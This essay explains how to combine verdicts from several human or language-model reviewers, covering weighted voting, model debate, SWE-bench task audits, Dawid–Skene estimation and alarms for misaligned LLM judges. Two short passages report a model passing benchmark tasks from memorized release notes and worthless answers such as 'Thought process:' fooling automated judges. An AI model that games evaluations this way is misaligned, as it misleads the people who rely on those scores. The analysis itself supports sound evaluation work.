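Counting flags gives every reviewer equal weight and does not give the probability that a reply is faulty after a particular set of verdicts. Bayes' rule does. Before anyone reads a reply, the odds that it is faulty are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Each verdict multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that verdict on a faulty reply divided by its probability on a good one. For these reviewers, a flag multiplies the odds by $0.8/0.1 = 8$ and a pass by $0.2/0.9 = 0.22$.

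After two flags and one pass, the odds of a fault are $0.25 \times 8 \times 8 \times 0.22 = 3.6$, a probability of 78%. After one flag and two passes, the odds are 0.099, a probability of 9%.

With logarithms, the multiplication becomes a weighted vote. If witness $i$ has detection rate $d_i$ and false-alarm rate $f_i$, and a share $p$ of all outputs is faulty, the log odds of a fault are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \;+\; \sum_{\text{flags}} \log\frac{d_i}{f_i} \;+\; \sum_{\text{passes}} \log\frac{1-d_i}{1-f_i}$$

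The shop should hold the reply if this total is greater than the logarithm of the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a missed fault. If the witnesses are independent, no other way of combining their verdicts has a lower expected cost, because this rule picks the action with the lower expected cost for every possible set of verdicts.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman derived the rule for members who recognize both options equally well, so that each gets a single weight, $\log\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}$. Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, reports that later work allowed a member's two error rates to differ, and stresses that the weights depend only on the members' reliability, while the base rate and how bad each error is affect only the threshold. If the shop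 improves the assistant until 20 replies in 1,000 are faulty, the reviewers' weights stay the same, but two flags and a pass now mean a 23% probability of a fault instead of 78%. A shop that considers both errors equally bad should then hold back only the replies that all three reviewers flag.

Weights matter most when the members differ a lot in accuracy. Shapley and Grofman give the example of a panel in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than letting one strong member decide alone. The optimal weights, 2.20 for each strong member and 0.41 for each weak one, raise this to 92.7%. With these weights, the strong members decide when they agree, and the majority of the weak members decides when the strong ones disagree.

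An automatic check may need very different weights for its flags and its passes. Suppose a script compares the parcel location in each reply with the carrier's records. It catches only 30% of faulty replies, because most faults have nothing to do with location, but it wrongly flags just one good reply in 1,000. Its flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 300, and its pass multiplies them by 0.70. If all three reviewers pass a reply, the probability of a fault is 0.3%, but a flag from the script raises it to 45%. If two of the reviewers flag a reply, a pass from the script lowers the probability only from 78% to 71%. A tester who gave the script one vote among four would lose most of its benefit.

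To use this rule, the shop must estimate each witness's error rates, even if it has no answer key. It can avoid this by asking reviewers how likely a fault is. Dietrich shows that if their probabilities can be taken at face value, the optimal rule adds up the log odds they report. People and models are often overconfident, so the stated probabilities may need correcting first. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models voted with weights based on their stated confidence. Corrected weights did slightly better than equal ones.

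### What discussion can correct and spread

A vote discards the reasons behind the verdicts. Suppose a reply says that a parcel is "on its way", but one reviewer has checked the carrier's log and found that it was returned to the warehouse. The other two read only the reply, which sounds fine, and approve it. In a secret vote the informed reviewer loses two to one, but if the three talk first, she can show the others the log.

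The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes discussion as a way of sharing sources. Each member then draws on more sources, so individual accuracy tends to rise, but the verdicts also become more alike because they rest on the same sources. A diverse group therefore has more to gain from discussion than one whose members already know the same things.

Reviewers may adopt a colleague's verdict without checking the reason for it, which makes a majority vote less reliable. Suppose the first of the shop's three reviewers announces a verdict, and each of the others copies it half the time and otherwise judges independently. The record still contains three verdicts, often unanimous, but the majority catches only 82% of the faults and wrongly flags 8% of the good replies. A single reviewer would achieve 80% and 10%, and three independent reviewers 90% and 3%, so copying removes most of the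 benefit of the second and third reviewers.

Evidence on whether discussion improves people's judgement is mixed. The encyclopedia conjectures that it usually does, but also cites work by Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie on groups that share misleading evidence, follow a bad opinion leader or fall into a cascade, in which each person defers to those who spoke earlier. Annotators in the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues rejected some of their own reasons after seeing them beside other people's, but without ground truth, the researchers couldn't count how many of these changes were improvements.

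### Debates between language models

Researchers can test discussion more easily with language models, because they can run the same panel with and without it on questions with known answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave five copies of a small model questions from seven test sets. In the voting condition, the most common first answer won. In the debate conditions, the models read one another's answers and revised their own for two, three or five rounds before the vote. The three debate formats differed in which answers each model saw. The table shows average accuracy over the seven sets.

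| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine debate set-ups | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate helped on some subjects but was much worse than voting on arithmetic. On questions from medical exams, Qwen scored up to 82% after debating and 79% by voting. On arithmetic, a single Qwen model got 81% right and a vote among five got 99%, but the panel scored 67% after five rounds of debate in which every model saw every answer.

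Choi and colleagues explain the general pattern with a model of belief. Suppose a debater's belief is three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads answers from five similar debaters, and on average three are right. Adding these to its own counts gives six against four, which is still 60%. Individual debates can drift towards the truth or away from it, but each debater's expected accuracy stays the same from round to round. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A vote before the debate is more useful because the debaters haven't yet influenced each other's errors.

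The proof assumes that debaters count answers and that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Advocates of discussion would deny this, but it seems to have been about right for these models, since the debaters' average accuracy hardly changed between rounds. When the researchers stopped debaters from changing an answer once it was right, which requires an answer key, Qwen's accuracy rose to about 83%, well above the vote. So discussion could be valuable if debaters recognized right answers when they saw them. Both models are small and old, and stronger ones may be better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

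### CANDOR and the objection from Nexus

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Consensus*, apply a panel of models to the oracle problem. Their tool, CANDOR, writes tests for Java programs. It first drafts each assertion from the program's own code, so the expected value is wrong if the code is wrong. In their example, a program should add up a list after squaring some entries and cubing others, but a bug stops it from cubing any. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the expected value in the draft assertion is 27, but according to the program's description it should be 147.

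Three "panelists", all copies of one reasoning model, then compare the draft with the plain-language description. A simpler model summarizes each panelist's long reasoning as a short verdict with reasons. Another model, the "curator", reads the three summaries and decides the final assertion. Xu and colleagues call this a panel discussion, but the panelists never see one another's answers, so one panelist's mistake can't influence the others. The table shows the share of correct assertions when the program under test was correct.

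| | HumanEvalJava | LeetCode, medium | LeetCode, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panelist | 82.4% | 85.5% | 82.7% |
| Majority vote of three | 89.6% | 91.0% | 87.7% |
| Curator weighs the reasons | 91.0% | 93.0% | 89.4% |

Most of the improvement came from having three panelists, and replacing the vote with the curator added 1.4 to 2 points. Condorcet's formula predicts that three independent panelists who are each right 82.4% of the time will produce a correct majority 91.8% of the time. The observed figure was 89.6%, so the panelists probably made some of the same mistakes.

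*Nexus* criticizes CANDOR for giving all its panelists the same description and instructions, so that they can all misread the description in the same way, and for never having them run code. The paper's tool, also called Nexus, gives four panelists different jobs, such as looking for unusual inputs or tracing a likely algorithm by hand. After a curator merges their views, the tool writes a program from the description and runs the assertions against it. If an assertion fails, a model uses the error message to revise the assertion, up to five times. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the shares of correct assertions on three of the seven test sets were as follows.

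| | HumanEval | TestEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80% | 55% | 46% |
| CANDOR | 92% | 66% | 46% |
| Nexus, panel only | 92% | 59% | 45% |
| Nexus, panel and code execution | 94% | 81% | 57% |

These results support the complaint about running code much better than the one about identical instructions. Without execution, the panel of specialists beat CANDOR on three of the seven sets and lost on four. On LiveCodeBench, neither panel did noticeably better than the model alone, but running code added 11 points. The paper overstates the case when it describes execution as evidence independent of the documentation. A model writes the trial program from that same documentation, so a misreading could end up in both the program and the assertion. The trial program is a pseudo-oracle, and Knight and Leveson found the same weakness in theirs.

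A panel can also make a model less accurate. With Qwen-32B, CANDOR's accuracy was 19% on HumanEval and 17% on MBPP, compared with 46% and 53% for the model alone. On LiveCodeBench, CANDOR raised accuracy from 10% to 36%. Condorcet's reversal, in which voting lowers accuracy when members are worse than chance, doesn't fit these results, because the panel helped only on the benchmark where the model alone was least accurate. The model may have been bad at some of the roles that CANDOR assigns. This is a reason to compare any panel with a single member before relying on it.

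### Screening the SWE-bench tasks

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks for testing AI systems. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A system reads the report and changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes tests the system can't see. The developers who fixed the original problem wrote those tests for their own solution, so other valid solutions sometimes fail.

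OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Each developer had first passed a qualifying test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 (no problem) to 3 on whether the problem report was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings on each question and discarded the task if that rating was 2 or 3, so a single developer could remove a task. It also discarded tasks with other serious problems.

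This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI conceded that the rule was probably too strict, but wanted to be confident in the remaining tasks. That choice was reasonable, because any bad task left in would distort every later score. Losing some good tasks did little harm, since about 540 tasks remained and only 500 were needed for the new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench Verified still contained many flawed tasks. By early 2026, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the systems or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported.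 They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a valid solution could handle differently. One test, for instance, called a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem report didn't mention.

The 59.4% overstates the error rate of the whole benchmark because the audit covered tasks that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may include more flawed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, describes the benchmark's error rate as relatively low. Even so, 82 flawed tasks are many more than one would expect to get past three good independent reviewers. If each developer independently caught 80% of flawed tasks, only one in 125 would have escaped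 all three. Even if every discarded task was truly flawed, the developers missed at least one flawed task in 15.

Perhaps each developer missed many flaws, or some flaws were hard for everyone to see. The engineers in 2026 may also have applied a stricter standard, and o3's failures had already narrowed their search to 138 suspicious tasks.

The flawed tests lowered scores by failing valid solutions, and they also passed a system that had already seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible because the problem reports left out necessary information. In one case, the model's written reasoning included information it had memorized from the project's release notes.

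OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that one too. In the audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each of these. The engineers had to form their own judgement before reading the automated analysis, which kept their first verdicts independent but still let them learn from other evidence. They passed disagreements on for further investigation. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, and a separate review by AI agents with a final human check found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so they could not catch any flaws it had missed in those tasks.

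## Estimating reliability without an answer key

A weighted vote needs every witness's detection rate and false-alarm rate, and measuring those directly takes an answer key. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they evaluate tests for a disease that no test detects perfectly. Statisticians have known for decades how to estimate the error rates from the verdicts alone. This works well if the witnesses make mistakes independently, but if some of them share mistakes, the method can rate the wrong witnesses as the best.

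### What agreement reveals

Any two of the shop's reviewers both flag 136 of the 1,000 replies, when chance alone would produce about 58. If the reviewers work separately and don't share mistakes, the extra agreement can only come from whether the replies are actually faulty. The more extra agreement there is, the better the reviewers must be at recognizing faults.

The extra agreement, as a share of all replies, is the covariance of the two verdicts. Let $p$ be the share of replies that are faulty and $J_i$ reviewer $i$'s detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A perfect witness has a $J$ of 1, and one who flags at random has a $J$ of 0. For two independent witnesses, the covariance is

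$$c_{12} = p(1-p)\,J_1 J_2$$

"Independent" here means conditionally independent. Among the faulty replies, and separately among the good ones, one reviewer's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. The shop's reviewers each have a $J$ of 0.70, so the covariance is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.0784$, which matches the 78 extra replies in 1,000.

A third reviewer adds two more covariances, and combining all three isolates one reviewer:

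$$\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}} = p(1-p)\,J_1^2$$

The tester can calculate the left side without knowing which replies are faulty. To separate the fault rate from $J_1$, the tester needs one more number, which comes from how often all three reviewers flag the same reply. Count a flag as 1 and a pass as 0, subtract each reviewer's average, multiply the three results for each reply, and average the products over all replies. If the witnesses are independent, the result is

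$$t = p(1-p)(1-2p)\,J_1 J_2 J_3$$

In the shop's data, each pair has a covariance of 0.0784, so $J\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 0.28 for each reviewer. The triple average $t$ is 0.0329. Dividing it by $0.28^3$ gives 1.5, which must equal $(1-2p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so $p = 0.2$. Then $J = 0.28/0.4 = 0.70$. Since each reviewer flags 24% of replies, the false-alarm rate is $0.24 - 0.2 \times 0.70 = 10\%$ and the detection rate is 80%.

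This works on a single batch only if the panel has at least three reviewers. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains why. Three reviewers who each answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of results. The shares of the eight patterns must add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the fault rate and two error rates for each of the three reviewers.

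| Witnesses | Observed frequencies | Unknowns if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 |

With three witnesses, the data are only just sufficient, and no frequency is left over to test whether the witnesses really are independent.

The estimates also require many faulty outputs. In a batch of 1,000 replies with 200 faults, chance typically moves the covariance of 0.0784 by about 0.007, or 9%, in either direction. With only 20 faults, the covariance is 0.0096 and chance moves it by about 0.004, or 41%. A team whose system rarely fails would need a much larger batch.

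### Two witnesses and two batches

With two witnesses and one batch, there are five unknowns but only three frequencies to estimate them from. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* illustrates the problem. The researchers fitted one model to the results of just two tests, a genetic test and a laboratory culture, on 93 samples from infected foot wounds. Many different sets of error rates fitted the results almost equally well, and the estimates depended on the calculation's starting values. The researchers didn't interpret those estimates and relied instead on a model with a third test.

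In 1980, Hui and Walter found another solution, using two populations with different disease rates. Each population supplies three frequencies, for a total of six. This matches the number of unknowns, which are the four error rates and the two disease rates.

The shop could do this with two versions of its assistant. Suppose the same two reviewers judge 1,000 replies from each version, and 200 of the old version's replies are faulty but only 20 of the improved version's are. Each reviewer's flag rate falls from 24% to 11.4%, and the covariance falls from 0.0784 to 0.0096. A 24% flag rate alone could come from a bad assistant or from reviewers who flag too many good replies. But the reviewers' false-alarm rates stay the same when the assistant improves, so the drop in flag rates must come from the drop in faults. Comparing the drop in flag rates with the two covariances gives all six unknowns.

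*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the conditions: the disease rates must differ between the populations, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests must be conditionally independent. Equal accuracy is a particular concern in software testing. Suppose the improved version writes so fluently that each reviewer detects only 60% of its faults. The method then estimates that 1% of its replies are faulty, when 2% are, and still puts each reviewer's detection rate at about 81%. Reviewers are more likely to be equally accurate on similar batches, but if the batches have nearly the same fault rate, the second adds almost no information.

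### The mirror solution

Even with enough frequencies, there are always two solutions. For the shop's data, one is that 20% of replies are faulty, and reviewers flag 80% of the faulty replies and 10% of the good ones. The other is that 80% of replies are faulty, and reviewers flag 10% of the faulty replies and 80% of the good ones. Every pattern of flags and passes has the same frequency under both, so collecting more verdicts can't show which is correct.

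*A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* describes the same ambiguity in medicine, where the results can't distinguish generally good tests from "catastrophically poor" ones. To resolve it, the tester has to assume that the reviewers beat chance, meaning that they flag faulty outputs more often than good ones. Assuming this of one reviewer is enough, because any other reviewer whose flags correlate positively with that reviewer's must also beat chance, and any whose flags correlate negatively must do worse than chance.

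The assumption is reasonable for most panels. It can fail on a narrow class of outputs, such as trick questions written to fool a particular kind of reviewer, or when someone mixes up the "pass" and "flag" labels on a form.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

The formulas above suit three witnesses who each give one yes-or-no verdict on every output. Real panels are often larger, and reviewers skip items or choose among several categories. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that handles these cases and is still the standard one. It looks for the error rates that would make the observed verdicts most probable, assuming that witnesses are independent. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes it as a loop:

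1. Guess which outputs are faulty, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as an answer key, and use it to calculate the fault rate and each witness's error rates.
3. Use those rates in Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each output is faulty.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guess, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

In later rounds, an output with an 80% probability of a fault counts as 0.8 of a faulty output and 0.2 of a good one. The method is an example of expectation-maximization, a general technique for problems in which some of the data is missing, in this case the answer key.

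The shop's three reviewers produce the counts in the first two columns below. The last column shows the truth, which the algorithm never sees.

| Flags on the reply | Replies | Majority's guess | Probability of a fault after one round | True share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103 | Faulty | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 98 | Faulty | 80% | 78% |
| 1 | 214 | Good | 7% | 9% |
| 0 | 585 | Good | 0.1% | 0.3% |

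The majority calls 201 replies faulty and 799 good. One reviewer flags all 103 replies that have three flags, about 65 of the replies with two, and about 71 of the replies with one. Measured against the majority, this reviewer has a detection rate of $168/201 = 84\%$ and a false-alarm rate of $71/799 = 9\%$. Both figures make the reviewer look more accurate than it is, because its own vote counts toward the majority.

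Bayes' rule then updates the odds that a reply is faulty, which are $201/799 = 0.25$ before any verdict. With the overly favorable rates, a flag multiplies the odds by 9.4 and a pass multiplies them by 0.18. A reply with two flags and a pass therefore has odds of about $0.25 \times 9.4 \times 9.4 \times 0.18 = 4$, or a probability of 80%. Repeating step 2 with the new probabilities gives a fault rate of 19.7%, a detection rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of just under 10%. After one round, the estimates are close to the true 20%, 80% and 10%, and further rounds bring them closer.

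The correction is larger for a weak reviewer. If the third reviewer caught only 60% of faults and wrongly flagged 30% of good replies, comparison with the majority would put these rates at 74% and 25%. The algorithm would eventually find the true rates and give this reviewer's votes less weight.

The starting point matters because of the mirror solution. Starting from the majority vote builds in the assumption that most witnesses beat chance. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts by giving every witness a random accuracy between 50% and 100%, which serves the same purpose. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) saves time by rounding each probability to a definite answer in every iteration.

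*ExeCRE* (2026) applies Dawid and Skene's algorithm to programs that a language model has written for the same task. It runs them on the same inputs and estimates each program's reliability from how often its outputs match the others', leaving out runs that crash or time out. This assumes that the programs fail independently for any given type of input. The programs written by Knight and Leveson's students and by the newer coding agents both violated that assumption.

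*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) runs the algorithm on only two language models, which sort code comments into categories. Two models are too few to determine the unknowns, even when there are more than two categories. With four categories, there are 27 unknowns but only 15 observed frequencies. The researchers supplied the missing information by setting the starting values from 400 human labels and assuming that each model tends to be right. This is sensible, but the results then depend on the labels and that assumption as well as on the models' agreement.

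### What happens when witnesses share errors

Now suppose that reviewers 1 and 2 trained together and picked up some of the same habits. Each still catches 80% of faulty replies and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. But the replies that both reviewers flag now include 67% of the faulty ones, instead of the 64% expected under independence, and 4% of the good ones, instead of 1%. Reviewer 3 trained elsewhere and remains independent of both.

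The shared errors add 0.03 to the covariance between reviewers 1 and 2, raising it from 0.0784 to 0.1084. The other two covariances don't change. If the tester knows that 20% of replies are faulty, the earlier formula gives

$$J_1 = J_2 = \sqrt{\frac{0.1084}{0.16}} = 0.82, \qquad J_3 = \sqrt{\frac{0.0784^2}{0.1084 \times 0.16}} = 0.60$$

All three reviewers are equally good, with a true $J$ of 0.70. Because the method attributes all agreement to accuracy, it overestimates $J$ for reviewers 1 and 2, who share mistakes, and underestimates it for reviewer 3, whose mistakes are independent.

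Usually the tester doesn't know the fault rate either, and the algorithm has to estimate it too.

| | Truth | Estimate if the fault rate is known | Estimate if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| $J$ of reviewers 1 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| $J$ of reviewer 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Fault rate | 20% | 20% | 23% |

The estimates in the last column reproduce the shares of all eight verdict patterns exactly, so a tester who checks the model's fit will find nothing wrong. If the tester knew the fault rate, one frequency would be left over to test the model against, but testers seldom know it.

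The effect on individual replies is worse than the table suggests. In 1,000 replies, reviewers 1 and 2 both flag about 56 that reviewer 3 passes. The algorithm gives each of these a 96% probability of being faulty, but only 48% of them are. When reviewer 3 alone flags a reply, the algorithm puts the probability at 5%, but the true figure is 14%. Anyone who followed these probabilities would discount reviewer 3, whose flags add the most new information.

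In the extreme case, reviewer 2 copies reviewer 1. The algorithm then estimates that neither of them makes mistakes, that 24% of replies are faulty, and that reviewer 3 catches only 57% of the faults. A team that runs the same language model twice and adds one human reviewer risks this result.

### The warnings from medical statistics

Latent class analysis is the statisticians' name for methods that infer a hidden status, such as diseased or healthy, from several imperfect indicators. Margaret Pepe and Holly Janes derived the formulas for three medical tests to show what the estimates depend on. In a 2005 working paper, *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, they concluded that the estimators "have no basis" when independence fails, and cautioned against using the approach in practice. They repeated the point about the lack of basis in the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis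 of diagnostic test performance* (2007), but concluded more mildly that researchers must carefully justify their assumptions about dependence, using a clear definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how each test works.

Their demand for a definition applies to software too. The algorithm divides outputs into the two groups that best explain the reviewers' agreement. If all the reviewers react strongly to rudeness, the groups may be "rude" and "polite" instead of "faulty" and "good", and the error rates will measure how well each reviewer spots rudeness.

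The method's defenders have two replies. The first is that treating one imperfect test as the truth may be worse. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates but is still much better than doing that. At the shop, reviewer 3 would seem to catch 57% of faults if reviewer 1's verdicts were the answer key. The algorithm's estimate, biased by the shared errors, is 67%, which is closer to the true 80%.

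The other reply is that errors are sometimes close to independent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* compared ways of identifying a gene variant and found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. According to the paper, researchers with more than three tests can check the independence assumption by adding correlations to the model and seeing whether it fits better, but if all the tests did share errors, the method would overestimate the accuracy of every one.

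If such a check shows that independence fails, researchers need a model that allows for dependence. Paul Albert and Lori Dodd examined such models in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004). According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, they showed that the estimated error rates depend on the form of dependence that researchers assume, yet it is "generally nearly impossible" to tell the competing models apart. Few panels have more than ten reviewers, and *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that telling the models apart is typically very difficult with ten or fewer tests.

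Dependence also adds unknowns. With three witnesses, even one dependence term makes eight unknowns for seven frequencies, so there is no unique answer, a problem that Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) address in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* therefore recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to specify in advance which ones are dependent. Two tests might measure the same substance in the blood, or all of them might miss mild cases. Similarly, in a shop, two raters might be built on the same language model, or some faults might be hard for everyone to see.

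Albert and Dodd's remedy was to find out the true status of some cases. According to the NIH summary, knowing it for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

### Methods for language-model judges

Panels of language models have revived interest in the problem, because models trained on similar data are likely to share errors. Three methods from 2026 estimate reliability from the models' verdicts, without human labels, but they make quite different assumptions.

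Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from physics, where it describes how neighbouring magnetic particles influence each other. Let $v_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ flags an output and 0 otherwise. For outputs with true status $y$, the probability of a set of verdicts is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} v_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} v_j v_k\Big)$$

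Each $h$ sets how readily a judge flags, and each $W$ sets how strongly two judges tend to flag together. If every $W$ is zero, the judges are independent and this is the Dawid–Skene model. If the $W$s are the same for faulty and good outputs, the best decision is still a weighted vote, but with adjusted weights. If the $W$s differ between faulty and good outputs, the best decision also depends on which judges flagged together.

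When judges share blind spots, a low number of flags can be evidence of a fault. Suppose 30% of a large panel flags a typical good output. Most faulty outputs are flagged by 90% of the judges, but some contain a trap that only 10% notice. An output flagged by 10% of the judges is then almost certainly faulty, because good outputs get more flags than that. A vote that assumes the judges are independent passes every such output, however large the panel. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that failures of this kind can persist as panels grow, even if each judge does better than chance.

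They tested the method on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a news summary was correct. The table gives the share of final verdicts that matched the reference labels.

| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
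| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Same dependence for both statuses | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Different dependence for each status | 90% | 79% | 68% |

Gains of seven or eight points over the weighted vote are substantial. The fitting uses no labels, but the researchers adjusted the method's settings by hand "for best performance". If they measured performance against the reference labels, labels did help, and a team without any might do less well. With six judges, the fullest model estimates 43 unknowns from 63 frequencies. There are more frequencies than unknowns, but Albert and Dodd's warning still applies, since a different form of dependence might fit almost as well and give different verdicts.

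*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores depend on the true quality of an output and on a few other hidden factors, such as its length or style, that sway many judges at once. To identify these factors, the method examines which judges' scores rise and fall together, sets aside links between small groups of judges, and extracts the factors shared across the whole panel. By default, it treats the strongest factor as quality.

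If judges respond more to length than to quality, the strongest factor will be length, and the method will remove quality as a distraction. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this seems likely, or choosing the factor that influences competent judges most evenly. In one dataset of peer reviews, a factor that the method had classed as a distraction had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, so the default choice of the strongest factor seems to have worked there.

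The researchers used panels of 11 to 20 small models. The method has two variants. SVD uses correlations between pairs of judges, and Tensor also uses three-way patterns. The table shows accuracy on five of the six classification and preference datasets.

| | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 69% | 74% | 78% | 75% |
| Better answer (PKU-BETTER) | 70% | 55% | 69% | 78% |
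| Safer answer (PKU-SAFER) | 70% | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Preferred answer (SHP) | 63% | 61% | 54% | 70% |
| Better summary (Summarize) | 60% | 71% | 70% | 81% |

On two of these datasets, Dawid–Skene did 15 points worse than majority vote, as one would expect if it had given heavy weight to a group of judges with shared errors. CARE's Tensor variant beat majority vote on all five datasets. Its SVD variant did best on toxic comments but about eight points worse than majority vote on SHP. Without labels, a team wouldn't know which variant suited its data.

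For numerical scores, CARE's headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error compared with a majority vote on the most favourable dataset. The reduction on that dataset is 9% compared with a plain average of the scores. Another test used worthless answers that fool automated judges. A majority vote accepted an answer consisting only of the words "Thought process:" as correct 67% of the time, and CARE never did. CARE still accepted the single word "Solution" 37% of the time, compared with 56% for a majority vote.

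*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) addresses a different weakness of the Dawid–Skene method, its appetite for data. On a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene has to estimate 20 probabilities for each judge, which is too many for a test set of a few hundred items. AGORA uses the fact that the points are in order. If $\theta$ is an item's true quality, it assumes that judge $i$ gives a score of at least $k$ with probability

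$$\sigma(\alpha_i\theta - \beta_{ik})$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The number $\alpha_i$ is the judge's reliability, and the $\beta$s describe how lenient the judge is. This takes five numbers per judge. When judges rate several qualities, such as coherence and relevance, AGORA also learns how those qualities go together, so that a rating of one helps to estimate the other.

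AGORA still assumes that judges are independent once the true quality is fixed. It models correlations between qualities, so it doesn't protect against errors that judges share. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA "inherits biases that all judges share" and shouldn't replace human evaluation when the stakes are high.

Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten models and measured how well the combined scores correlated with human ratings of summaries, dialogue and translations. AGORA had the highest correlation on every dataset, but it beat a plain average by only 0.005 to 0.027. With only 50 items, the Dawid–Skene method did worse than the plain average on all three datasets. CARE did slightly better than the average on the full datasets and the same or slightly worse with 50 items. This suggests that its larger gains elsewhere may depend on a bigger panel.

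Some of Ahn's panels contained two models from the same family, and AGORA still beat the plain average in 96% of those panels. This is only weak evidence that shared errors are harmless, because they also make the plain average less accurate.

### Alarms that don't assume independence

A more cautious tester can work out which error rates are possible instead of estimating them. For example, a reviewer flags 240 of 1,000 replies. If 200 replies are faulty, the reviewer may have caught anywhere from none to all of them. Catching all 200 means a false-alarm rate of 5%, catching 160 means 10%, and catching none means 30%. If 500 are faulty, the reviewer caught at most 240, or 48%. The tester can list every possible pair of catch rate and false-alarm rate for each possible number of faulty replies.

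Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses such lists as a warning system in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. The tester sets a minimum standard for the judges and checks whether any answer key would let all of them meet it, given their verdicts. If none would, at least one judge must be below the standard.

Suppose the shop requires each reviewer to be right on at least 90% of faulty replies and at least 90% of good ones. Each can make at most 100 mistakes in 1,000 replies, so two reviewers can make at most 200. But the shop's two independent reviewers disagree on 208 replies, and one of them is wrong each time, so together they made at least 208 mistakes. At least one has failed the standard, whatever the fault rate and however their errors are related.

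The alarm doesn't identify which reviewer has failed. It also depends on each test item having a right answer. If the alarm goes off only after the tester adds a supposed answer key to the panel, the key may be wrong, as some of the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified were.

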